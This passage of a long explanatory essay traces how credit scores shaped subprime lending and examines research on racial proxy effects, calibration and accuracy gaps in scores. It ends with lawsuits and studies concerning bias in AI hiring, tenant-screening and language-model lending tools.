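Investors could use the scores to estimate the losses on a pool of loans without meeting any borrowers. In an invented example, a pool contains 1,000 one-year loans of $100,000 each, to people with scores near 600. Past records suggest that 5% of such borrowers will default and that each default will cost $40,000. The expected loss is 50 × $40,000, or $2 million, which is 2% of the money lent. A little over 2 percentage points of extra interest would cover that loss, so lenders could accept people they used to refuse and charge them more.

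Poon describes this as a change from screening people out to pricing their risk. One subprime lender, First Franklin, had the slogan "Score it, price it, close it". Sales of securities backed by subprime mortgages rose from $37 billion in the first quarter of 2003 to $114 billion in the first quarter of 2006. Over roughly the same years, the share of new mortgages that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards fell from 62% to 35%.

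The calculation depends on the 5% default rate and the $40,000 loss per default, and neither is part of the score. If house prices fall, struggling borrowers cannot sell or refinance. If 15% then default and each default costs $50,000, the loss is $7.5 million, even though every borrower's score was correct on the day of the loan. People at 600 may still default more often than people at 700, but the price is badly wrong.

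Poon traces FICO scores through letters, software and rating manuals, and makes a convincing case that this is how they became the common measure. She does not estimate how much mortgage lending would have happened without them. Ireland and Spain had housing booms and crashes in the same years, and the FICO score was not central to their mortgage markets.

### What happened at 620

*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2010), by Benjamin Keys, Tanmoy Mukherjee, Amit Seru and Vikrant Vig, examines how credit scores affected the care lenders took. Investors were much more willing to buy subprime loans with scores of 620 or more. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 are almost identical, but a lender could expect to sell the loan at 621 quickly and might have to keep the one at 619. If lenders were equally careful with both loans, borrowers at 621 should default very slightly less often.

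The researchers studied loans for which borrowers had supplied little proof of income, where a lender's own checks mattered most. About twice as many of these loans reached investors just above 620 as just below it, and those just above it defaulted 10 to 25% *more* often. If 10% of the loans at 619 went bad, 11 to 12.5% of those at 621 did. The researchers concluded that lenders had stopped looking closely at borrowers whose loans they could easily sell. Loans with full proof of income showed no such jump, which is consistent with this explanation.

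In *Securitization and Moral Hazard* (2014), Ryan Bubb and Alex Kaufman disputed the cause of the jump in defaults. They argued that lenders had taken 620 from Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's guidelines as the score below which an application needed extra scrutiny, and would have done so whether or not they meant to sell the loan. On their account, the jump is not evidence that selling loans made lenders careless. Keys and his colleagues defended their interpretation in later work.

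Both sides agree that lenders examined people at 619 more carefully than people at 621, and that this extra attention kept out borrowers who would have defaulted. This finding matters most for the reputation of scores because lenders could find risks that the score had missed. A cut-off meant to make lending consistent had become the score above which lenders checked borrowers less carefully.

### Other explanations of the crisis

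Some people blamed greedy investment banks or dishonest brokers rather than scores. Poon finds these explanations incomplete, because greed does not explain how investors came to trust loans they had never bought before. During the 2008 election campaign, others blamed Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac for making too many loans in the name of affordable housing. Poon replies that Fannie Mae started to underwrite subprime loans directly only in 2006, to win back customers from private companies. The fall in the two companies' share of new lending supports her argument. But they did take part in the subprime market, having bought some $170 billion of other companies' top-rated subprime securities.

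Adelino, Schoar and Severino, in *Loan Originations and Defaults in the Mortgage Crisis* (2016), put more weight on house prices. They found that lending had grown at all income levels, and that middle-class borrowers and people with good scores accounted for a larger share of defaults in the crisis than before it. This weakens any account in which scoring simply led lenders to approve people who could not pay. It fits the example above, in which falling prices break the link between a score and its expected loss.

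The crisis did little harm to the reputation of credit scores. The law review article *Credit Reporting's Vicious Cycles* reports that economists widely agree scoring is more accurate and less discriminatory than the underwriting it replaced, but adds that inequality in lending persisted. Most critics blamed the people who had used the scores, much as Fair Isaac had blamed overrides.

### A second score

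Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac kept requiring FICO scores, in versions that were more than twenty years old by the 2020s. The three bureaus had created a rival, VantageScore, in 2006, but the two companies did not accept it for the loans they bought. A 2018 law led their regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, to set up a process for approving other scores. In October 2022 the agency approved VantageScore 4.0 and a newer FICO score, and planned to require lenders to supply both.

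In July 2025 the agency's new director, William Pulte, announced that lenders could use VantageScore 4.0 instead of the old FICO score but would still have to get reports from all three bureaus. Pulte presented the change as a way to bring competition to a market that one company had dominated.

Competition between scores creates a problem that Fannie Mae faced in 1995, when it received the loans that Freddie Mac's software had rejected. Suppose two scores are equally accurate but make different mistakes, as the methods in Rona-Tas's test did, and a borrower has 612 on one and 634 on the other. If lenders may choose a score for each loan, they will submit the 634, and the companies will end up with loans whose scores are too high on average. Requiring each lender to use the same score for all its loans would largely prevent this, but the same borrower could then pass at one lender and fail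 at another because they used different formulas, as applicants did when every company had its own scorecard.

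## Studies of whether credit scores are neutral

FICO and VantageScore use different formulas, but both rely on the same credit bureau files, and neither may include race. Leaving race out makes a score blind in the sense used earlier. Race can still affect the score, because variables correlated with race can pick up part of its predictive power. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias.

### How a missing variable returns

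Suppose that an applicant's risk of default follows a simple rule:

risk = a + b × loan + c × group

"Loan" is 1 for someone who has borrowed from a finance company, a type of lender that serves many people whom banks turn away, and 0 for everyone else. "Group" is 1 for members of group B and 0 for members of group A. If a developer leaves out the group, the weight that best fits the data for "loan" changes from b to

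b + c × d

where d is group B's share of the people with such a loan, minus its share of the people without one. The extra term, c × d, is the proxy effect. It vanishes if the groups are equally risky once the loan is taken into account (c = 0) or if the loans are equally common in both groups (d = 0).

In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 members, and 250 people in group A and 750 in group B have a finance company loan. Group B makes up 75% of the people with loans and 25% of those without, so d is 0.5. The example sets a at 4%, b at 4 percentage points and c at 6 points. Without the group variable, the weight on the loan rises from 4 points to 7 (4 + 6 × 0.5). The table shows the predicted risks under three models. In the third, a benchmark, the developer uses the group to estimate the loan's true weight of 4 points, then drops the group and gives everyone the same starting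 risk.

| Model | A, no loan | A, loan | B, no loan | B, loan | Gap between group averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the group | 4% | 8% | 10% | 14% | 8 points |
| Leaves the group out | 5.5% | 12.5% | 5.5% | 12.5% | 3.5 points |
| Benchmark with no proxy effect | 7% | 11% | 7% | 11% | 2 points |

Banning the use of group membership in scoring cuts the gap from 8 points to 3.5. The proxy effect accounts for 1.5 points of the remaining gap. The other 2 points arise because more people in group B have a kind of loan that goes with higher risk in both groups. The ban also hurts people in group A who have a finance company loan. Their true risk is 8%, but the model estimates it at 12.5% because they resemble group B.

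Hyman has argued that banning the use of race and sex made scoring models more discriminatory. The example doesn't bear this out when the comparison is with a model that scores race openly, since everyone in group B has a lower predicted risk in the second row than in the first. The claim has some support relative to the benchmark, because members of group B with a finance company loan have a predicted risk of 12.5% instead of 11%, and the reason can't be seen in the formula.

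How much this matters depends on the size of the proxy effect, c. Earl Isaac's test at Household Finance implies that c was small among the company's existing borrowers. But the scorecards of the 1970s also used facts such as housing, occupation and sometimes ZIP code, which probably correlate with race more than a repayment record does. Hyman's claim is therefore more plausible for those scorecards than for a modern bureau score.

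### The Federal Reserve's 2007 report

Measuring a proxy effect requires data on people's credit records, later repayment and race. For three decades after the 1974 Act, nobody outside the industry had all three for a national sample. Lenders could not ask about race except on mortgage applications, and the bureaus' files recorded dates of birth but not race or sex.

The Federal Reserve, which wrote the rule against lenders asking for this information, considered lifting it several times. It last refused in 2003, partly because it feared that lenders would use the information to discriminate, according to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022). Most of the opposition to lifting the ban had come from banks. In the same year, Congress ordered the Federal Reserve to study credit scores, alongside the FTC's study of insurance.

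The Federal Reserve Board's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring and Its Effects* (2007) used 301,536 anonymous records from the credit bureau TransUnion, dated June 2003. It also used the same people's records from December 2004, which showed who had fallen seriously behind on payments in the intervening 18 months. As a federal agency, the Board could also get their race, sex, age and national origin from the Social Security Administration.

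The records came with two commercial scores, but the staff did not have the formulas, so they built their own score using fixed rules that imitated the industry's methods. They used separate scorecards for people with few accounts, people with clean records and people with serious past problems. The rules selected 19 of the 312 facts in the TransUnion files, including the time since the last late payment, the share of the credit limit in use and the average age of a person's accounts. The score predicted repayment about as well as commercial ones.

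The staff then looked for proxies in three ways:

- They removed each of the 19 facts in turn and recalculated the scores.
- They added each of the unused facts in turn.
- They recalculated the points in "race-neutral" and "age-neutral" settings. For race, one setting used only non-Hispanic white borrowers, so that no fact could gain weight by standing in for race. Another used everyone but included race in the estimation, as in the benchmark in the table above.

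Adding or removing a single fact usually changed a group's average score by a point or less on a scale from 1 to 100. The race-neutral settings barely changed any racial group's average score or the model's accuracy. The staff also found no proxy effect for sex. These results support a stronger claim of blindness than the absence of race from the formula does, because the points given for other facts do not appear to act as a proxy for race.

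The results for age were different. On the clean-record scorecard, removing the average age of accounts raised the scores of people under 30 by 5.4 points and those of recent immigrants by 6.7. But the age-neutral settings showed that scores were slightly too low for people aged 62 or over and slightly too high for the young. This is because the length of a credit history separates good risks from bad ones better among people of the same age than across ages, so a model that ignores age gives it too little weight. Recent immigrants also repaid better than their scores implied, because their American credit records began only when they arrived, however long they had borrowed elsewhere.

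Average scores still differed widely between groups, at 54.8 for Asian Americans, 54.0 for non-Hispanic white people, 38.2 for Hispanic people and 25.6 for Black people. When the staff adjusted for age, sex, marital status, an estimate of income based on neighborhood, and other neighborhood characteristics, more than half of the gap between Black and white people disappeared, as did about three-quarters of the gap between Hispanic and white people.

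No lender used the Board's model, and the sample was too small for the staff to test the model on people whose data had not been used to build it. The staff also lacked data on wealth and employment, and could observe repayment only for people who had credit.

### Two meanings of disparate impact

In 2010, Federal Reserve economists repeated the test with the same records. The 2007 staff had mostly kept the 19 facts fixed and recalculated the points. Those facts might have been chosen because they stood in for race, so the 2010 economists also let the algorithm choose the facts again in eight settings that were neutral for race, sex and age. Average scores by race and sex still hardly changed. One reason was that d in the formula above was small. Few of the 312 facts had a correlation with race above 0.05, though some measures of past payment came close to 0.1 for Black borrowers.

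The economists concluded that the scores had no disparate impact by race, but they used the term only for a proxy effect, which is narrower than its legal meaning. In the invented example, they would count only the 1.5 points that come from the proxy effect, while an applicant using the effects test could start from all 3.5. Kumar and colleagues point out that the Federal Reserve's finding strengthened the position of credit scores, even though it depended on the Fed's own definition of a proxy.

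The economists found a small effect on older people but recommended leaving it alone. They would have preferred developers to estimate their models in an age-neutral way, but developers generally lacked the data. Banning the average age of accounts from the models would have reduced their accuracy too much.

### Geographic stand-ins for race

In *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions*, Sandy, Chance and colleagues (2025) set out to show how a researcher could test for discrimination without data on anyone's race. They took 497,949 VantageScores from North Carolina in March 2010 and used the racial makeup of each person's ZIP code as a stand-in for their race. VantageScore does not publish its formula, so they approximated it using data in people's credit files. Their approximation explained about 75% of the variation in scores.

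The researchers then added ZIP code data to their approximation of VantageScore. Among people with the same credit characteristics, those in a ZIP code that was 45.2% Black had a predicted score 9.2 points lower than those in a ZIP code that was 3.5% Black. The researchers found no such difference for ZIP codes with more Hispanic residents. Nine points is small on a scale from 300 to 850, but it can matter to someone near a cut-off. The difference may reflect factors that VantageScore counts but the approximation missed.

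Sandy and colleagues built a race-neutral version of the formula by re-estimating it in 71 ZIP codes where at least 97.1% of mortgage applicants were white. In the ZIP codes with the most Black mortgage applicants, this version predicted an average score of 658.7, compared with 658.9 for the original. The researchers took this as evidence that the credit characteristics were unlikely to be proxies for race.

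This test resembles the Federal Reserve's but is much weaker. The Federal Reserve recalculated how well each fact predicted repayment, but Sandy and colleagues had no repayment data, so they recalculated how each fact predicted the score. VantageScore applies the same formula everywhere, so it should look the same in white ZIP codes as in Black ones, even if its points contain a large proxy effect. In the invented example, a finance company loan adds 7 points of predicted risk in every neighborhood, and this test would find 7 everywhere. The result is evidence that VantageScore applies its formula consistently, but not that its points are free of proxy effects for race.

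### The same score, different repayment

Researchers can also test a score without knowing its formula, by checking whether people with the same score repay equally often. The Federal Reserve Board found that scores predicted repayment within every group it studied, but that Black borrowers defaulted more often than other people with the same score, and Asian borrowers less often. Differences in loan terms and interest rates explained almost none of these gaps.

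*Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on a far larger scale, linking credit bureau records to census data and federal tax returns for more than 25 million people. The table shows average VantageScores in 2020 and the share of people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650 who fell at least 90 days behind on a debt in the next four years. The Hispanic figure in the last column is based on the gap reported in *Why do some people pay loans on time?* (Horwich, 2026), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis.

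| Group | Average score, 2020 | Later delinquent, among people scoring 650 |
|---|---|---|
| Asian | 746 | 39% |
| White | 719 | 47% |
| Hispanic | 670 | about 52% |
| Black | 621 | 61% |

A score is *calibrated* if the same score means the same average risk in every group. This score is not calibrated, and its errors favor the groups with lower scores. On average, Black borrowers with a score of 650 are a worse risk than white borrowers with the same score, so a lender that relies on the score alone gives them better terms than their later repayment justifies.

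VantageScore's own researchers had reported in 2022 that their score showed no such bias, but they used ZIP codes in place of race. Bakker and colleagues reproduced that result and traced the disagreement mainly to the ZIP codes. Much of the problem is that ZIP codes average together borrowers of different races. If one neighborhood is 60% Black and another 10%, and everyone else in both is white, the figures in the table imply delinquency rates of about 55% and 48% at a score of 650. That 7-point difference is half the 14-point difference between Black and white borrowers. The North Carolina study has the same weakness.

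The result reverses when researchers compare people with the same repayment behavior. Bakker and colleagues also looked at people with no delinquencies before or after the date of the score. Among these people at age 25, according to Horwich, Black consumers scored more than 30 points lower than white consumers, Hispanic consumers scored 13 points lower, and Asian consumers scored 10 points higher. The gap for Black consumers shrank by more than half by middle age but did not close. Researchers call this kind of gap between people who behaved the same way *balance* bias.

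So the score is too generous to Black borrowers as a group and too harsh on Black borrowers who always pay. This can happen because the same score goes to some people who will pay and some who won't, and the mix differs between racial groups. The computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and two colleagues proved that when groups default at different rates, no score can remove both kinds of bias, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

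The invented lender that refused everyone with a late payment illustrates this. Its rule was calibrated, since 5% of those approved and 20% of those refused would default in both groups. But among people who would have repaid, it refused 17% in group A and 46% in group B. To bring group B's figure down to 17%, the lender would have to approve about 310 more people from that group, of whom about 62 would default. The rule would then be balanced, or nearly so, but no longer calibrated, because about 11% of approved borrowers in group B would default, compared with 5% in group A.

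Data cannot settle which errors count as unfair, so people have to choose. A lender cares most about calibration because it determines losses, while an applicant who has never missed a payment has good reason to care about balance.

### Bias and noise

A biased score is wrong in one direction for a group, while a noisy score makes more errors in both directions, rating some good risks too low and some bad risks too high. Noise can harm a group even when the group's average score is correct. In another invented example, 100 people out of 1,000 would default in each of two groups, but one group has long credit records and the other has thin ones. The lender breaks even when about 9% of borrowers default, so it approves only people whose predicted risk is below 9%.

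| | Long records | Thin records |
|---|---|---|
| Lower-risk score | 800 people, 2.5% default | 400 people, 6% default |
| Higher-risk score | 200 people, 40% default | 600 people, 12.7% default |
| Approved | 800 | 400 |
| Refused, but would have repaid | 120 | 524 |

People with long credit records and people with thin ones repay equally often, and every predicted risk is right on average. The lender still approves twice as many people with long records, because thin records give it less information.

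Blattner and Nelson tested how well the VantageScore ranks mortgage applicants by risk, using TransUnion records for 50 million people linked to property deeds and marketing data. They used a standard measure of ranking, the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who defaults has a worse score than a randomly chosen person who repays. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7 to 9% lower for minority and low-income applicants, so if it were 0.80 for everyone else, it would be about 0.74 for them.

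To correct for selection bias, the study estimated how refused applicants would have repaid. One estimate used refused applicants' other debts, such as car loans. The other relied on banks lending more freely just before examiners check whether they serve their local communities. The extra borrowers approved then provide evidence about people near the cut-off. The two methods gave similar results.

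Blattner and Nelson then tested whether the ban on using race had caused the lower accuracy by building a separate model for each group. This made little difference, even with machine learning and hundreds of facts from the credit files. The lower accuracy came mainly from the data. About half of the gap came from differences in the number of loans, the length of credit histories and past defaults in the files. The rest was concentrated among people with clean files, possibly because lenders report defaults unevenly or because some groups are harder to predict.

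In a simulated mortgage market, making scores equally precise for everyone cut the gaps in approval rates by about half. That figure depends on the simulation's assumptions, including that lenders' errors follow a bell curve and that lenders do not change their prices. The finding about accuracy is much firmer than the finding about approvals. Blattner and Nelson also point out that thin files perpetuate themselves, because someone who cannot get a loan cannot build the record needed to get the next one.

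These results qualify the claim that scores are accurate. Scores rank borrowers by risk in every group, but less accurately in some. *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* (Caro, Gillis and Nelson, 2025) argues that fair lending law has overlooked this because regulators and courts compare approval rates and interest rates but rarely ask whether a model predicts equally well for everyone. The paper proposes that regulators measure both differences in lending outcomes and differences in predictive accuracy. Less than a year later, the CFPB removed from Regulation B the legal test to which the proposal would have added this second measure.

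### Who gains from machine learning

A more flexible model can find patterns that a scorecard misses, so it might help people whom older scores misjudge. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used score with a machine learning model of default and found that the score misclassified many borrowers, especially those with low scores. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it handled poor data better, and this moved these groups up in the ranking.

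Blattner and Nelson cite a 2020 paper by Fuster and colleagues for the opposite concern, that machine learning can reduce approval rates for disadvantaged groups. A small example shows how greater accuracy could do this. One hundred people from each of two groups have a single late payment, and a simple model gives all 200 a 9% risk of default, just low enough for the lender above to approve them. A more flexible model finds that those who were late recently have a 13% risk and the rest have a 5% risk. If 40 people in group A and 60 in group B were late recently, the lender now refuses them. Defaults among the 200 fall from 18 to 5, but group B loses 60 loans and group A loses 40.

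Better prediction sorts people more finely, and a group gains if more of its members move up past the cut-off than down past it, so the result depends on where people start. If the simple model had put all 200 at 12%, the lender would have refused everyone, and a model that picked out the better risks could only have added approvals. This may be why the two findings differ, since Albanesi and Vamossy found the most mistakes among people with low scores, many of whom lenders were already refusing.

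Albanesi and Vamossy's findings also don't necessarily contradict Blattner and Nelson's conclusion that better technology cannot fix thin files. Blattner and Nelson asked whether a new model narrows the difference in accuracy between groups, while Albanesi and Vamossy asked whether it is more accurate than an existing score. A model could raise accuracy for everyone and leave most of the difference in place.

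### The case for the scores

Defenders of scoring can cite much of this research. Scores predict repayment within every group studied, and the best test for proxies found almost none for race. Groups with lower average scores also repay less often, and if anything the scores understate the large differences in repayment. A lender that could use race would probably treat Black borrowers worse, as happens to group B when the invented model scores the group.

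Defenders can also argue that a score records unequal circumstances but does not create them. In the data from Bakker and colleagues, 73% of Black Americans and 36% of white Americans had been at least 90 days late on a debt by age 30. The most common cause was an unpaid phone, television, electricity or gas bill sent to a debt collector, well before most people have a mortgage. Nearly everyone in each group had a credit file by that age, so a lack of files does not explain the gap.

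A lender that gives up scores needs another method, which has usually been staff judgment. In the Boston study, that judgment worked against minority applicants, and the Federal Reserve Board found signs of a similar problem among lenders that used scores. At a given score, Black and Hispanic people appeared to be refused more often, and Black borrowers paid higher interest rates. Missing information, such as the size of a down payment, could explain part of these differences, but any part that was discrimination came from lenders' decisions rather than the scores. Kumar and colleagues are wary of algorithms in lending, but they find it credible that scoring expands credit to minority applicants compared with other methods.

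The defense of credit scores is strong on prediction and on the comparison with loan officers, but weaker in its account of unequal circumstances. Bakker and colleagues found that income and wealth account for at most 10 to 35% of the gaps in repayment, and that similar gaps remain among people who continuously earn more than $300,000 a year. Where people grew up mattered more. By comparing children who moved at different ages, the researchers estimated that childhood surroundings explain at least half of the differences in repayment between hometowns. They offer only tentative reasons, such as social networks and habits learned early. It is therefore fair to attribute the gaps to unequal circumstances, but those circumstances include more than having less money.

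Critics such as Rice and Swesnik (2013), in *Discriminatory Effects of Credit Scoring*, argue that discrimination created segregated neighborhoods where people of color had little access to affordable credit and had to rely on expensive fringe lenders. The Federal Reserve's finding that the points assigned in scoring contain no hidden race variable does not answer this objection, which concerns the credit records being scored.

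An unpaid utility bill can enter a credit file through a debt collector, but bureaus have traditionally not recorded rent and utility bills paid on time. Someone whose main regular payments are rent and electricity can therefore lose points for missing payments but gain few for making them.

There is also little evidence that scoring narrowed differences in borrowing between groups. The Federal Reserve Board compared household surveys from 1983, before the first general-purpose scores, with surveys from 2004. Debt had become more common in nearly every group, but the differences had mostly changed little or widened. So much else changed in those years that the comparison is only weak evidence of whether scoring narrowed or widened the differences.

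### Who could run these tests

Every convincing test of credit scores by race needed data that neither lenders nor their critics have. The Federal Reserve used Social Security files, and Bakker's team, which included Census Bureau staff, used census and tax records. Blattner and Nelson used a marketing company's data to identify minority applicants. VantageScore and the North Carolina researchers had to use ZIP codes, which Bakker and colleagues showed can be quite misleading.

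Kumar and colleagues explain that Regulation B also lets a lender ask applicants about race to test its own compliance, if it tells them that answering is voluntary. Few lenders do so. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, and her co-authors suspected that lenders feared the results would support claims of bias against them.

Even the government researchers did not have the formulas. Anyone with scores, repayment records and data on race can test calibration and balance, as Bakker and colleagues did. The proxy test requires the facts a score uses and the points it assigns to them, and ideally the loans its developer used to choose them. The Federal Reserve could run it only on a model its own staff had built. Nobody appears to have published an independent proxy test of a FICO score or a VantageScore, which would require the developer's cooperation.

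## Claims that AI systems are unbiased

AI systems that screen job applicants, tenants and borrowers are at least as hard to check from outside as credit scores, and the companies that sell them defend them much as lenders defended scorecards. Workday, whose software many employers use to handle applications, makes a claim of blindness, in the sense used earlier, when it says its AI tools assess qualifications and not protected characteristics (*Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, BIN 1340, Dayton, 2026).

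A company benefits more from claiming that its AI system is unbiased if people look less closely at a decision because a machine made it. *Cerrando una brecha*, a Spanish-language article on algorithmic discrimination, contends that calling algorithms objective ultimately serves to make people trust them. Psychologists have tested parts of this idea.

### The same act by a person and by an algorithm

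Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, asked people to read about a fictional technology company that hired almost no women. Half read that a human resources specialist had systematically given women lower ratings, and the other half read the same story with an algorithm in place of the specialist. Later studies changed the question or the readers. In the fourth, each person compared two companies, one of which used an algorithm, and the fifth took place among technology workers in Norway.

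| Study | People | Average rating | Algorithm | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 230 | The decision-maker was objective (0 to 100) | 51 | 25 |
| 1 | 230 | The decision-maker discriminated (0 to 100) | 80 | 89 |
| 2 | 770 | Outrage at the discrimination (0 to 100) | 61 | 73 |
| 3 | 458 | Outrage at the company, before readers heard of any discrimination (0 to 100) | 24 | 11 |
| 3 | 458 | Outrage at the company afterwards (0 to 100) | 65 | 60 |
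| 4 | 211 | Blame for a company that hired few women (0 to 100) | 54 | 60 |
| 4 | 211 | Praise for a company that hired many women (0 to 100) | 42 | 51 |
| 5 | 155 | Outrage at the discrimination (1 to 7) | 6.2 | 6.6 |

Readers thought the algorithm was twice as objective as the specialist, though both had done the same thing. They were also less outraged by it, mainly because they did not think an algorithm could dislike women. When the researchers described the programmers as men at a company known for sexism, readers were more outraged at the algorithm. In the last of the eight studies, people were less likely to hold a company legally liable for discrimination by an algorithm than by a person.

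The effect is real but modest. The first 240 people in the second study showed no statistically reliable difference in outrage, so the researchers registered a plan to recruit more. The difference was clear in the full sample and appeared in five more experiments. The largest of those had 1,503 participants, chosen to resemble the British population, and its effect was among the smallest. If you picked one reader of each version at random, the one who read about the human would be more outraged about 57% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

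The third study points the other way. People disliked the company for using an algorithm before they knew of any discrimination. Learning of the discrimination then increased outrage less toward this company than toward the one with the human specialist. But outrage toward the company with the algorithm started higher, and the final difference between the two was too small to be reliable. Among the Norwegian workers, the gap in outrage was larger for those who rated themselves as knowledgeable about AI, so greater self-rated knowledge did not go with harsher judgment of the technology.

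All these readers learned that discrimination had occurred, but the two sides in the disputes over credit scoring usually disagreed about whether it had. In *Can algorithms legitimize discrimination?* (2021), the marketing scholars Andrea Bonezzi and Massimiliano Ostinelli came closer to those disputes by studying whether people see unequal outcomes as biased at all. People were less likely to suspect bias when an algorithm had produced the disparity, because they believed algorithms apply the same rules to everyone. Members of the disadvantaged groups reacted the same way. In the 1970s, scoring's defenders encouraged the same inference from rule-following to equal treatment.

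Research on advice is more mixed. In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes avoided it, even when it forecast better than a person. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found in 2019 that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, although professional forecasters did not. People seem to trust algorithms until they see them fail. A refused applicant rarely sees a scorecard or a hiring tool fail, because nobody learns whether she would have repaid the loan or done the job well.

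These experiments measure public reactions, but credit scores owed their reputation for objectivity more to regulators. For AI, the attitudes of judges and agencies may therefore matter more than public outrage.

### Workday's hiring tools in court

The most important American case is about hiring. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and got none of them. He applied for one at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2024), Workday asked a federal court in California to dismiss his suit, arguing that it only sold software and that the employers made the decisions.

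Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims that Workday had meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claims continue. Federal law makes an employer's "agent" responsible along with the employer, and Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers had handed part of their hiring to Workday. The judge cited *Manhart*, the 1978 pension case, for the rule that employers cannot escape liability by delegating such work. She also refused to treat software and people differently, because doing so "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era" (quoted by the law firm Epstein Becker Green). Connecticut has since put a similar principle into law. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that since October 2026 employers there may not use AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

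So the court did not share the leniency that Bigman and colleagues found in the public. But it ruled only that Mobley had alleged enough to proceed, and he still has to prove his case. Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, so the 2026 change to Regulation B does not affect his claim.

The proof is running into the same difficulty as credit cases did. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants over 40 to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to bring class actions over race, sex, age and disability as well. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), it argues that:

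- nothing shows that its AI ever scored most of the 15,000;
- each employer decides which features to switch on and how to use them;
- the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data from Workday contains no ages;
- the people who joined report the same results from the 112 employers that used a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that did not.

The missing ages are a serious problem for the plaintiffs, as missing data on race was for refused borrowers. Estimating ages might help, since résumés often give a graduation year. Mobley's lists a 1995 degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black men's college, from which a reader can infer his probable race, sex and age. A hiring model could use the same facts as proxies for those traits.

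The comparison between employers is much weaker evidence than it sounds. People joined the suit because employers had turned them down or never answered, so their results would look alike even if the AI features had made rejection more common. Rejection is also the normal result, since the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. A useful comparison would measure the share of all applicants in each age group who advanced with and without the features.

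Judge Lin is due to hear both motions on March 9, 2027. The plaintiffs have kept their claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*. The case could also change who is liable for a formula. Under Regulation B, the lender is liable even if it bought the score. If Mobley wins, the company that built the tool will be liable too, and that company is in a much better position than its customers to test the tool.

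### A score for tenants

The suit against SafeRent, a company that scores rental applicants for landlords, ended in a settlement. Mary Louis, a Black security guard in Massachusetts, applied for an apartment in 2021 with a reference from a landlord she had paid on time for about 17 years. She also had a housing voucher, under which the government guarantees part of the rent. SafeRent gave her a score of 324 and advised the landlord to decline her application.

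Her lawyers argued that the score counted credit history and debts unrelated to rent but did not count the voucher, and that this harmed Black and Hispanic renters most. In 2023 a federal court allowed the main claims to proceed under the Fair Housing Act, although the landlord had made the final decision. In November 2024 the court approved a settlement of about $2.3 million in which SafeRent admitted no wrongdoing. For five years, SafeRent may not give landlords a score for applicants with vouchers unless an outside organization acceptable to the plaintiffs has validated it.

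That condition is stricter than anything in Regulation B, which lets a lender validate its own system. But it applies to only one company and one kind of applicant, and it will expire. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the score was discriminatory.

### Language models that read applications

AI in lending has had lighter checks. In 2017 the CFPB told the online lender Upstart that it did not intend to take enforcement action over the company's model, which used information about applicants' education. In return, Upstart agreed to report on how it decided which loans to approve and whether it was reaching people whom lenders had neglected. Kumar and colleagues recount that several Democratic senators objected to the use of education, and that advocacy groups complained that the CFPB had not tried to replicate Upstart's fairness analysis. The agency had more information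 than any applicant but still relied on the lender's test.

Anyone with access to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can test it by submitting invented applications, which is not possible with bureau scores. In 2024 Donald Bowen and three colleagues gave several models mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's stated race and credit score. On average, a Black applicant needed a score about 120 points higher than a white applicant to have the same chance of approval. When the researchers added an instruction to decide without bias, the gap in approvals almost disappeared.

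A lender would not normally tell a model an applicant's race, so the first result overstates the risk in practice. In the second, one sentence of instructions changed the answer, which shows how fragile findings about language models are. A scorecard's points, by contrast, stay fixed until someone revises them.

Studies of how AI models screen résumés differ on which groups the models favor. Jiafu An and three colleagues (2025) had five models score about 361,000 invented résumés. The models rated women higher than equally qualified men overall, but rated Black men lower than white men. These differences changed the chance of being hired by one to three percentage points. Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks (2025) added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Their models then favored Black over white candidates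 and women over men, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Instructions to avoid bias did not reliably reduce these gaps.

All the models in these studies are older than those employers can buy in late 2026, so the figures are weak evidence about today's products. The studies' disagreement is more informative, because the direction of the bias depended on the model, the prompt and the job. To show that its tool is neutral, a vendor would have to test each employer's version, not just the underlying model once.

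Regulation B's definition of credit scoring fits language models badly. A credit scoring system must evaluate applicants "mechanically", and a language model may give different answers about the same file on different days. A lender that used one to decide applications would probably be using a judgmental system, unless it had set up the software to always give the same result for the same facts. The lender would also have trouble writing adverse action notices, because the model's explanation of a refusal may not describe what caused it.

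Employers and lenders often answer concerns about biased AI by saying that a person makes the final decision. Kyra Wilson and colleagues (2025) tested this safeguard by having 528 people choose job candidates using simulated AI recommendations. Without recommendations, or with neutral ones, participants chose white and nonwhite candidates about equally often. When the recommendations were severely biased, participants followed them in up to 90% of cases.

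### Colorado, California and the EU

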